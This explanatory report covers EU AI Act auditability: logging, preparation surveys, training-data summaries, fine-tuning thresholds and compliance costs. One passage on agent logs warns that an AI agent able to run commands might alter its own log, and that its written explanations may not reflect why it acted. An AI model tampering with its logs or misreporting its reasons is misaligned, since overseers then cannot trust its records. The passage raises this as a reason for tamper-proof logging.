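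Lenders can reduce the conflict by storing names separately from the log and giving few people the key that joins them. They can also keep full inputs for a year and then only the model version, score and decision, which still show that the right version ran. A hash of all the inputs together would let an examiner confirm that a document from the applicant matches what the model received, without the log revealing the inputs. Hashing each input separately gives much weaker protection. If incomes are recorded in steps of €100 up to €200,000, a computer can hash all 2,000 possible values almost instantly and find the one that matches.

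To check a lending system for fairness, an auditor may want to compare refusals by ethnic group, but many lenders avoid collecting the data this requires. Log entries can also contain personal data about staff. A loan officer might reasonably object if a manager used the logged times at which the officer opened files to measure productivity.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the international draft, notes that logs need not be kept indefinitely and that an outside party should receive them only if it can store them securely and delete them afterwards. A supervisor who asks a lender for a year of decisions is asking it to copy a million people's financial records, so a sample would often be better.

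### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. A lender's agent might read an application, request a credit report, run the scoring model, notice a missing payslip and email the applicant. The log needs an entry for each step, rather than one per decision. Each entry has to record what the agent had read by then, the exact request it sent, the reply, and the identifier of the earlier step that led to this one. The international draft mentions handoffs between AI systems as a source of log data, but it was not written mainly for agents.

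Rerunning the agent to check it isn't safe, because it would send the applicant another email. An examiner can replace the real credit bureau and email server with their saved replies, but this works only until the agent does something different. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole sequence has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of doing so. After the first difference, the saved replies may no longer match the agent's requests. An agent's log is therefore more useful for reading about what the agent did than for reproducing it.

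The logs also get larger. At 20 kilobytes a step, an application with 100 steps takes 2 megabytes, so a million applications a year would take 2 terabytes instead of the 4 gigabytes for the simple entry. Nobody can read that much, so the lender needs software to pick out steps that changed something, such as a payment or a message, and steps where the agent tried something it had no permission to do.

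An agent that can run commands might be able to alter its own log, so a separate program that the agent can't modify should write the entries, ideally at the point where the agent sends requests to other software. A log recorded there won't include reasoning that never leads to a request, and the agent's written explanation may not accurately describe why it acted.

### Whether logging duties change a system's architecture

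No published study appears to show that a logging duty changed a system's architecture. The high-risk duties haven't begun, and Foalem and colleagues did not compare developers with and without a duty. Lenders who want replay will probably save inputs instead of requesting them again, archive every model they release and avoid suppliers that won't name a version. This is an inference from what a replay needs, and nobody has measured whether lenders do these things.

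The little direct testimony available suggests that the changes are small. BAUER GROUP writes that its products already keep structured logs and need only the additional fields the Act requires. This is one company's own estimate, and it uses a list of fields that is wrong for most systems. But the international draft allows the logging component to sit outside the AI system, so a lender could attach one to an existing scoring service without rebuilding it, provided that the service exposes its inputs and model version.

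## What companies have changed so far under the EU AI Act

Changes by developers of general-purpose models are better evidence of the AI Act's effect than the plans of lenders or recruiters. These developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A lender that redesigns its logs in 2026 is preparing for duties that begin in December 2027, and it can drop the work if the law changes again.

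From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Legislators softened this duty after companies had begun complying with it. According to Cooley, the July 2026 amendments reworded it so that the Commission and member states support companies in building that knowledge, so each company has less to prove.

### Early preparation for the high-risk duties

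Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of preparation in *From Obligation to Specification*. They interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from academia, and then ran an online survey. When it closed on 11 March 2026, the deadline for credit scoring and recruitment was still 2 August, less than five months away. Only 15 people answered the survey. They worked in research, consulting, software and manufacturing, five of them in high-risk contexts.

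Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least fairly important for their organisation or projects. Four said their organisation systematically monitored developments, and six said theirs was trying out measures or adapting its processes. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Other respondents said their organisation had not started, or were unsure how far it had got.

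None of the respondents collected evidence automatically or ran compliance checks in the software that tests and releases their code. The most common practices, each reported by 40%, were reviews based on checklists, tables or wikis, and the use of AI tools under set policies with an audit trail. There is little other direct evidence on whether the Act pushes teams towards automated pipelines, and these results suggest that it hasn't so far. But teams may start by hand and automate once they know what evidence they need. Almost half spent less than 10 hours a month working out and checking their legal duties, too little to justify a pipeline that takes hundreds of hours to build.

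Respondents in high-risk contexts scored 40 out of 100 on an index of readiness, compared with 60 for the rest. They may have judged themselves more strictly because they have the most to do. The gap could also be due to chance, since one group had five people and the other had ten. Respondents blamed low readiness on the daily pressure to deliver products and uncertainty about what the Act's provisions mean for a particular project. The sample came from the researchers' networks and mailing lists, so it probably over-represents people already interested in the Act.

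An earlier and much larger survey also found little preparation. Deloitte Legal Germany asked 500 people responsible for AI decisions in September 2024, and 53.8% had taken no measures to comply, according to the news site Forkast. The two surveys questioned different kinds of people, so we can't compare them to tell how fast preparation has progressed. Large banks may be further ahead, since those in the ECB's 2025 workshops were already preparing for the high-risk duties.

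A company's first task is to find out which of its systems count as high-risk. A compliance checker, usually an online questionnaire that indicates which parts of the Act apply, can help. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) presents these tools as a cheap and practical way for developers to learn what the law requires. The spread of these checkers suggests that companies are classifying their systems, but there appears to be no published count of how many have finished an inventory, added an approval step or postponed a high-risk product.

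### Missing standards and the 2026 delay

Engineers who started early had few precise rules to follow. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and it requires their developers to check the data for bias, but it sets no minimum scores. The technical standards meant to turn these duties into tests were not ready.

Suppose a recruitment company wanted to check in January 2026 whether its model treated men and women alike. Of 100 male applicants, 60 were qualified, and of 100 female applicants, 40 were. The model shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else. It passed a test that compares how often it rejected qualified men and qualified women, because it rejected none of them. It failed a test that compares shortlisting rates, which were 60% for men and 40% for women. With no final standard yet, the company had to choose a test itself. If the final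 standard required the other test, the company might have to retrain the model and rewrite part of its documentation.

Lai and colleagues cite interviews about the standards with 23 organisations, where the main obstacles were tight deadlines, high costs, overlapping regulation and uneven participation on the committees that write them. These affected start-ups and smaller firms most. Legislators have since tried to reduce the overlap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. A medical device maker could then follow one set of standards, but the standards bodies still have to write it.

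The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, legislators adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original August deadline. For most of that time, a careful company had to assume that the original deadline might stand, so it should have finished most of its work before the delay was certain. The March survey suggests that few companies had, perhaps because they already expected more time.

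No published study appears to have measured whether companies slowed down after July. Ethisphere, a compliance research company, surveyed 134 organisations in June and July, too early to record much of a reaction. It advises companies to start measuring their own use of AI now, and Cooley advises clients to keep planning. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, the consultant Sharma argues that business customers will keep asking AI vendors for evidence whatever the legal date, but does not support this with a count of questionnaires. The claim is plausible because a bank buying a scoring model in 2026 will probably still be using it in 2028.

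The delay may even have sped up some releases. Systems already on the market are exempt, so vendors have a reason to launch before 2 December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. A survey of the same companies before and after July 2026 about staff, budgets and release dates could show which effect was larger.

### What developers of general-purpose models owe

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to produce two sets of documentation. The developer must give the first set, on request, to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. This set covers the model's architecture and size, how the developer trained and tested it, where the data came from, and the computing power and energy used. The second, shorter set goes to companies that build the model into their own products. For example, a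 lender that uses a language model to read loan applications would need this set to describe the model's abilities and limits in its own technical file.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either set of documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission confirms that the summary requirement covers open-source models. For models already on the market on 2 August 2025, the summary is due by 2 August 2027.

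The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form that marks which entries are for the authorities and which are for downstream developers. The other two chapters cover copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Developers that don't sign the code have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

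Both sets of documentation are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Article 53 has changed the records developers keep. They can examine only the training summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the AI Office's six-page template for it. The developer selects a size range for each type of data, such as text or images, and describes public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data made by other models. The developer also explains how it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

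The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI Office won't check it against the training data item by item. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the office will act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of scientists. An inaccurate summary could therefore go unnoticed unless someone outside the company has evidence against it.

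### Training summaries before and after enforcement

The duty to publish summaries took effect exactly a year before the power to enforce it, so their effects are easier to separate than in most of the cases covered so far. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for the summaries. The January count comes from the paper by Blankvoort and Pandit, who work at the lab. The August and December counts come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

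| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count, but no major developer had published one |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Developers had the same duty to publish a summary of training content in January and August 2026, but from 2 August the Commission could fine them up to 3% of annual turnover for failing to do so. The dates on individual summaries support the view that the threat of fines mattered. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, 231 days later and three days before enforcement began. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, on the market since November 2025, and is dated 2 July 2026.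 OpenAI was on time after enforcement began, as its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release.

California also requires developers to post summaries of the datasets behind generative AI, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes. That requirement could explain why developers disclosed more about their data in general, but not why they used the EU template, named their Irish subsidiaries as the provider and finished in July.

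The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. Earlier in August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The requests may have prompted these later summaries, but the Commission didn't say which companies it had contacted.

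Some developers signed the code of practice but still did not publish summaries of their training data on time. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the descriptions of training data that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all signatories, had published for their newest models by December 2025. Each was only a few lines long. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that summaries from OpenAI and Google were still missing. Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025 but has since published summaries for three models. The lab grades these about the same as summaries from the companies that signed.

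### What the summaries added

The earlier descriptions were very general. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one sentence, as a mix of public information from the internet and information from partners, users and staff. OpenAI's (2026) GPT-5.5 system card, published in April, repeats that sentence almost word for word. Anthropic had disclosed somewhat more. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which gave a cut-off date for the web data and described how Anthropic's crawler treats websites that don't want their content collected.

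| Developer | Description in 2025 | Later summary | Lab's grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One sentence on GPT-5 | GPT-5.2: size ranges, one named dataset, crawler's name, dates of crawling | C+ and D+ |
| Google | A short passage on Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro family: size ranges, but no named public dataset | C+ and C |
| Anthropic | A longer passage on Claude 4 | Claude Opus 5: one named dataset and an adequate account of the crawler | C and D+ |
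| Mistral | A short passage on Mistral 3 | Mistral Large 3: no name for its crawler as of August | C and C |

The GPT-5.2 summary contains facts that the system cards lacked. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source. It also says it used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and synthetic data from several of its earlier models.

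Copyright holders get little usable information. The template requires developers to list the domains they crawled most, but OpenAI lists only types of site, such as research repositories and government resources. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that named the websites. Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff date instead of the period when it collected the data, and its account of filtering largely repeats its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* criticises Anthropic for not naming the services that supplied user data or the models that produced synthetic data.

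The size ranges give only a rough idea of how much data a model was trained on. Maynard compared 11 models in July and found that a small open model with three billion parameters falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5. That range has no upper limit, so a developer already in it could double its training data and still report the same range.

Some smaller developers did much better. The French company Pleias earned the top grade for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss project Apertus came close. Full disclosure is possible, at least for developers that chose their data with publication in mind. The lab graded the summaries using its own method, which scores up to 242 details. A low grade doesn't mean that a summary breaks the law.

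Open Future suggests that large developers were delaying and may not want to admit that they all train on nearly the same public data. They probably also want to avoid lawsuits, since naming a website gives the site's owner evidence for a claim.

The summaries don't show that developers changed how they collect data or train models. A developer can fill in the form after training. OpenAI seems to have reused its text, since the GPT-6 Astra summary matches GPT-5.2's almost word for word, apart from a higher range for video, later dates, an earlier start date for crawling and a new list of models that produced synthetic data. The duty may have made developers record those details more carefully, but that would be a small change.

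### Transparency scores and changes to products

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from data sources to the effects of a model once people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the year the Act's duties began. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

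Some of the decline in index scores was real, because certain companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. But Wan and colleagues also changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Some companies that had prepared reports for the index in 2024 didn't do so in 2025, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. The decline therefore doesn't show that the Act made companies more secretive.

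Companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than the rest. Most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies rather than training data, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. The index also does not measure compliance with Article 53. IBM had the highest score ever, 95, and Writer was also in the top group, but in December the AI Accountability Lab reported that it could find no training summary for four IBM models and two from Writer.

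Another duty has had a more visible effect on products. Since 2 August 2026, new systems that generate text, images or other media have had to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Anthropic now marks Claude's text and images for users everywhere. It applied the European requirement to all its customers, perhaps because one version is simpler to run than two. Marking is not an auditability requirement in the sense used here, because a label doesn't help an examiner check how a model was built.

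Some companies have held products back. The study of compliance checkers cites Meta, which decided not to release an advanced model in the EU and said the reason was regulatory uncertainty. The AI Act was only part of that uncertainty. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on research that attributes slower launches of language models to data protection law, which is much older than the AI Act. Meta's newer models have EU training summaries, which suggests that it has not stayed out of the market.

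### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many companies fine-tune a general-purpose model by training it further on their own data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company's training summary describes only the fine-tuning data and refers to the original model for the rest.

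A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a lender retrains all the parameters, N is the same in both calculations, so the lender reaches the threshold at a third of the original tokens, or 5 trillion. A lender with 200 million tokens of customer letters would use one 25,000th of that.

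The limit is lower if the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original model took to train. The guidelines then set it at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. If the model in the example falls into the lower category, the limit drops from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. The lender would still be far below it, but a company teaching the model a new language might not be. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore gives its customers more room to adapt the model. The training summary is little help because its size ranges are too broad for a precise estimate.

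There appears to be no published evidence that the threshold has changed how companies adapt models. Most companies probably never come near it, so they have no reason to train less or choose a different method. Microsoft published a summary for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of DeepSeek-R1, although the extra training was probably well below a third of the original training. Staying below the threshold also does not exempt a company from the high-risk duties. A company that lightly fine-tunes a language model and sells it for ranking job applicants would still be the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027.

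## Fixed compliance costs and the advantage of larger firms

From December 2027, a company that sells its own model for ranking job applicants will need a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. It will need one whether it sells one model or fifty, so a firm with many models pays less per model. The German banks that built their own capital models had on average about a hundred times the assets of those that didn't, which is consistent with a high fixed cost.

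### One model and fifty models

If the quality system costs F, each model costs a further c, and the firm has n models, the average cost per model is

F/n + c

The research institute CEPS, which had estimated the Act's costs for the European Commission, puts an entirely new quality system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance (*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, 2021). Over five years, F is therefore between €550,000 and €687,000. There is much less evidence for c. A post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, gives €9,500 to €14,500, plus staff time, for each system that the provider assesses itself. The table uses the lower value of F and €12,000 for c.

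| Situation | Cost per model, one model | Cost per model, fifty models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality system yet | €562,000 | €23,000 | 24 |
| No quality system yet, and €50,000 of staff time per model | €612,000 | €73,000 | 8 |
| Suitable quality system already in place | €12,000 | €12,000 | 1 |

If each model earns €500,000 a year, the cost in the first row is about 22% of the small firm's revenue over five years and less than 1% of the large firm's. The staff time in the second row is invented, but it shows how quickly the ratio falls when firms have to repeat more of the work for every model.

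The calculation also assumes that a quality system for fifty models costs no more than a system for one, which can't be quite right. A rough check comes from medical devices, where the trade association MedTech Europe (2024) surveyed manufacturers on what notified bodies charged to certify their quality systems. The fee was €72,000 for certificates covering one or two devices and €192,000 for those covering 100 or more. That is at least €36,000 per device for the smallest group and at most €1,920 for the largest. Across individual certificates, the fee had almost no correlation with the number of devices (0.023), so this part of the cost seems largely fixed.

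### The dispute over the AI Act estimates

In 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the proposed Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also warned that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Mueller drew on a study by CEPS, which objected to both figures.

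CEPS is right that the €31 billion estimate is too high. The estimate seems to come from applying a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, but CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which on its own would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The full 17% also applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements in its normal work, and most developers presumably check whether their models are accurate even when the law doesn't require it.

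The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. It appears to be the top estimate for setting up a quality system plus one year of maintenance, and the sum is correct. The disagreement is over how many firms would have to pay it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality systems out of the official impact assessment because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one. Tech Monitor quotes a rebuttal that calls the full cost a "truly exceptional case". Mueller replied by quoting the original study, where the range covers both the quality system and the assessment of one AI product. If the range does cover both, the one-model figures above count that assessment twice, which changes the €562,000 by only about 2%.

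The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a device maker, which already needs a quality system under device law. It is less convincing for a ten-person company that sells recruitment software, because product safety law gave that company no reason to build one. The two sides disagree about whether such firms belong in the first or third row of the table, and therefore about whether size matters much. Neither side seems to have counted how many small AI firms have a quality system.

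Newer estimates are higher but come from parties with a stake in the outcome. SoftwareSeni cites a joint industry statement that puts the cost at €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which opposes the Act, still uses Mueller's total in its headline but also cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, more than two-thirds of it for certification. A company that sells credit-scoring or recruitment models doesn't need an outside certificate, so most of that cost wouldn't apply to it. All these figures are forecasts, and nobody can measure the real cost of the high-risk duties until companies have to meet them.

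### What medical device makers report

Medical device makers have had to meet stricter EU rules since May 2021, and their costs suggest that the fixed cost, F, is not always larger than the cost per product, c. In MedTech Europe's survey, a quality certificate cost device makers an average of about €630,000 in fees and staff time. A certificate for technical documentation, which higher-risk devices need, cost about €3.6 million. If these are F and c, a firm with one product pays €4.25 million, and a firm with fifty pays €3.63 million per product, or 14% less. The averages come from a few dozen responses, and one certificate often covers several devices, so the true cost per device is probably lower. But if most of the cost recurs with each product, a small firm's main difficulty is finding several million euros before its first sale.

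Large firms may also get better at the process. Among firms that had been through one assessment of technical documentation, 77% said later ones went faster, but they reported no improvement for quality certificates.

The same survey, which covered 138 device makers and 73 diagnostics makers in spring 2024, is one of the few to separate large firms from small and medium-sized ones.

| | Large firms | Small and medium-sized firms |
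|---|---|---|
| Device makers that prefer the EU for a first launch, before and after the new rules | 72%, then 39% | 77%, then 58% |
| Diagnostics makers that prefer the EU for a first launch, before and after | 85%, then 45% | 92%, then 80% |
| Diagnostics makers with fewer projects to develop new products | 44% | 59% |
| Diagnostics makers without a notified body | 9% | 37.5% |

Large firms moved their first launches away from Europe more than small ones did, but that doesn't necessarily mean the rules hurt large firms more. A large firm can launch in the United States first and come to Europe later, while a small one may have no sales staff outside Europe. MedTech Europe suggests a similar explanation.

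About 23 of 39 small diagnostics makers cut back on new products, compared with about 14 of 32 large ones. This is consistent with the fixed-cost argument, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The difference in access to notified bodies is much larger, though it had narrowed since 2022, when 53% of the small firms had no agreement with one. Once firms had an agreement, size mattered little to the wait. In MedTech Europe's *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), device makers of all sizes took about 19.5 months to get a quality certificate.

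*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) reports a survey of 35 software makers. Of the 26 that had planned a launch, six had cancelled one because of the rules. Eight of the 23 with more than one product had discontinued at least one. Six of the 35 were withdrawing at least one product from the EU market while still selling it elsewhere, and ten were at least considering closing down.

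The 35 responses came from 691 invitations, and companies in trouble had more reason to reply. Even if the 35 had been a random sample, the share leaving the EU could be anywhere from about 8% to 33%. Thirty-one of the companies were small or medium-sized and only four were large, so the survey can't show whether large firms fared better, though all four also complained of the cost. Fifteen companies had to move their software into a higher risk class, which brought in a notified body and stricter evidence requirements, yet they did not report a significantly greater burden than the others. With so few firms, the survey could have missed a real difference, but respondents may also have been expressing a general dislike of the regulation.

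A larger survey, of 245 manufacturers based mostly in Germany, found that 53% had cut research projects because of the rules and 40% no longer launched innovations in the EU. The four industry bodies that published it write in *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation, competitiveness* (2025) that they wanted evidence to support a revision of the law. They recorded each company's size but did not publish the answers by size. About a third of the manufacturers with EU factories planned to move some or all production abroad, but these manufacturers also blamed energy prices, wages and a shortage of skilled workers.

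All of these surveys rely on companies' own judgments of how a regulation affected them. A manager who dropped a product with poor sales can truthfully say that the cost of recertifying it was the reason. Companies that closed before the survey can't answer, which would make the effect look smaller. Outside checks are rare, and where one exists it is not reassuring, since MedTech Europe itself points out that manufacturers and notified bodies report significantly different times for the same certification process.

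Manufacturers' opinions of regulators can also reflect their political aims. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, describes an American survey, partly funded by a device makers' trade association, in which 75% of respondents rated their experience with the EU as excellent or very good, against 16% for the FDA. The EU's rules have become stricter since then, so both generations of manufacturers may have been right. But in both periods, the industry complained most about the regulator it was trying to change.

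The European Commission, which has somewhat less at stake, reached a similar view in its own evaluation. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* summarises the evaluation as finding that the rules are making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and have hurt the competitiveness of small and medium-sized firms in particular.

### Evidence from data protection law

No comparable study of the AI Act exists. The closest causal evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities could enforce from 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to visit from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

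The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each vendor's percentage share of all links between websites and vendors. It is close to 0 for a market of many tiny vendors and 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose one vendor has 50 links and five others have 10 each, so the index is 3,000. If websites drop two of the small vendors, the index rises to 4,375, even though the big vendor has gained no customers.

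| | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Concentration, privacy-compliance vendors | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

The 17% rise in overall concentration came from Google and Facebook. Without their services, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

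The study has no proper control group, because the law covered most sites with European visitors, so Johnson and colleagues infer causation from timing. About three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, and nothing similar happened during the rest of the year. They also cite Peukert and others, who looked at websites as an American user would see them and found that concentration rose there too.

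The return to normal by December is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. In advertising, where regulators were most critical, concentration was still 6% above its starting level.

Only part of this finding applies to auditability requirements. Websites dropped the vendors, probably because a well-known vendor seemed safer or worked better. The cost of a quality system did not force the vendors out. A bank choosing a scoring model might likewise prefer a large supplier whose documentation it expects to pass an inspection. But a website can remove an advertising vendor in minutes, while a bank may need years to replace a model, so any effect on banks would probably be slower and last longer.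 The GDPR also encourages companies to share data with fewer partners, which rules on documentation or testing don't do. The study is therefore good evidence that legal risk can push customers towards large suppliers, but weak evidence about the effect of the fixed cost F.

### What managers planned when they heard about regulation

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 1,245 managers at US companies with at least 50 employees. All of them read a short introduction to AI in business. A control group then read about issues such as bias and safety, with no mention of law. The other managers read one of four texts: on a proposed general AI law, on the agency that regulates their industry, on existing law such as liability for negligence, or on California's privacy law. The managers were assigned to groups at random, so differences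 between the groups' answers should come from the texts.

Managers who read about the general AI law planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes the following year, a drop of about 16% from the average of 3.4. The text about the industry's own regulator had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. A reminder of existing law reduced planned AI use at least as much as news of the proposed law, so some of the reaction was to legal risk in general rather than to any new duty.

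The general law also changed how managers divided a hypothetical AI budget, without reducing the total. They gave 3 percentage points more to strategy and took most of it from staff training and AI products bought from vendors.

Planned adoption fell more in firms with revenue below $10 million, as expected from the fixed-cost argument. But the bill in question, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have applied only to companies with at least $50 million in annual revenue or personal data on more than a million consumers. Many of the small firms whose managers cut their plans would probably have been exempt, though an exemption would help them only if their managers knew about it.

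In a later Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers stress that they measured intentions rather than behaviour. Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, whereas a company facing a new law would hire a lawyer to find out what it required. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), also reports that the texts made managers more concerned about ethical issues, so some may have scaled back for ethical reasons, which a regulator would welcome.

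### Relief for small firms

The AI Act's 2026 amendments are meant to reduce both F and c for smaller companies. Besides the simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept, Orrick lists quality-system expectations more proportionate to company size, lower caps on fines, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under an authority's supervision. Small mid-caps qualify if they have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

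Nobody has yet estimated how much these measures save. If they halved F for a firm with one model, that firm would pay €287,000 over five years, still about 12 times as much per model as the firm with fifty. The saving could be smaller if customers ask for the full documentation anyway, as a bank's validators might.

A size threshold can remove the burden altogether for firms below it, and the new US bank guidance partly does this by concentrating on banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But harm doesn't always depend on the size of the company, since a recruitment firm with 20 employees can screen a million applicants.

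Uncertainty about cost is a separate problem. In MedTech Europe's survey, 45% of device makers said they could not predict their certification and maintenance costs for the next year. A company with only one product may not survive an unexpected bill that a company with fifty could absorb. Freyer and colleagues note that the proposed reform of EU device law would make notified bodies' fee structures clearer. This might help small firms more than a modest cut in the fees.

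Some small firms do well under strict rules by specialising in one approved product. In Svempe's survey, 12 of the 35 companies had only ever had one approved product. Between 60% and 69% of respondents thought certification worthwhile when selling to doctors, hospitals, governments or insurers, compared with 23% when selling to consumers. Once a small company has its certificate, the cost that was a barrier to it also discourages new competitors. The FDA has also authorised change plans for makers with varying levels of experience.

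### Buying instead of building

Compliance software also spreads the fixed cost, since its supplier can write templates and checks once and sell them to hundreds of companies. The customer still needs someone who understands the model well enough to fill in the templates. Buying a finished model saves more, because the Act requires a quality system only of providers, and a lender that uses a vendor's scoring model under the vendor's name is a deployer, not a provider.

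If 100 small lenders with no quality system each built one model, they would each spend €562,000 on compliance over five years, or €56.2 million in total. If they all bought from one vendor, its compliance cost would come to €5,620 per lender. With five vendors of equal size, it would be €28,100, a twentieth of the cost of building alone. The fixed cost therefore gives small lenders a strong reason to buy, but it doesn't limit the market to one supplier. Five equal vendors would score 2,000 on the concentration index, below the 2,500 threshold that US competition authorities used for highly concentrated markets at the time of the GDPR study.

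Other forces could still reduce the number of vendors. A vendor with more customers may collect more repayment data and build a better model. Buyers worried about legal risk may also choose the best-known name, as websites did in 2018. The number of websites using privacy-compliance tools was tiny but more than doubled by the end of that year, and the market for those tools became 56% more concentrated. A new rule can evidently concentrate a market around a newcomer, because the early leader, TrustArc, did not benefit. In the few cases where a website had used both TrustArc and a competitor and then dropped one, it always dropped TrustArc.

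Regulation also may not lead companies to buy more from vendors. After reading about the general AI law, the managers in the experiment planned to spend a smaller share of their budgets on vendors' products, perhaps because they worried about answering for a system they had not built. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops developed their own credit-scoring models, but those were large banks that could afford to.

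If small lenders turn to a few vendors, more of them will be able to use well-tested models, but each vendor's mistakes will affect more applicants. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 2% of good borrowers. If three lenders use different models whose errors are unrelated, all three will refuse about one good borrower in 125,000. If they share a model and a cut-off, all three will refuse one in 50. Real models make many of the same errors, so the true difference is smaller. If a hundred lenders shared five models equally, an authority would have five models to inspect instead of a hundred, but a fault it missed in one of them would affect the customers of twenty lenders.

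## Building systems to fall outside the rules

A lender that buys a scoring model leaves most of the compliance work to the vendor. Each rule applies only to systems that meet its definition, so a developer can sometimes avoid that work altogether by building a system that doesn't. Developers clearly have a reason to do this, but it is much harder to show that any of them has redesigned a product for that reason.

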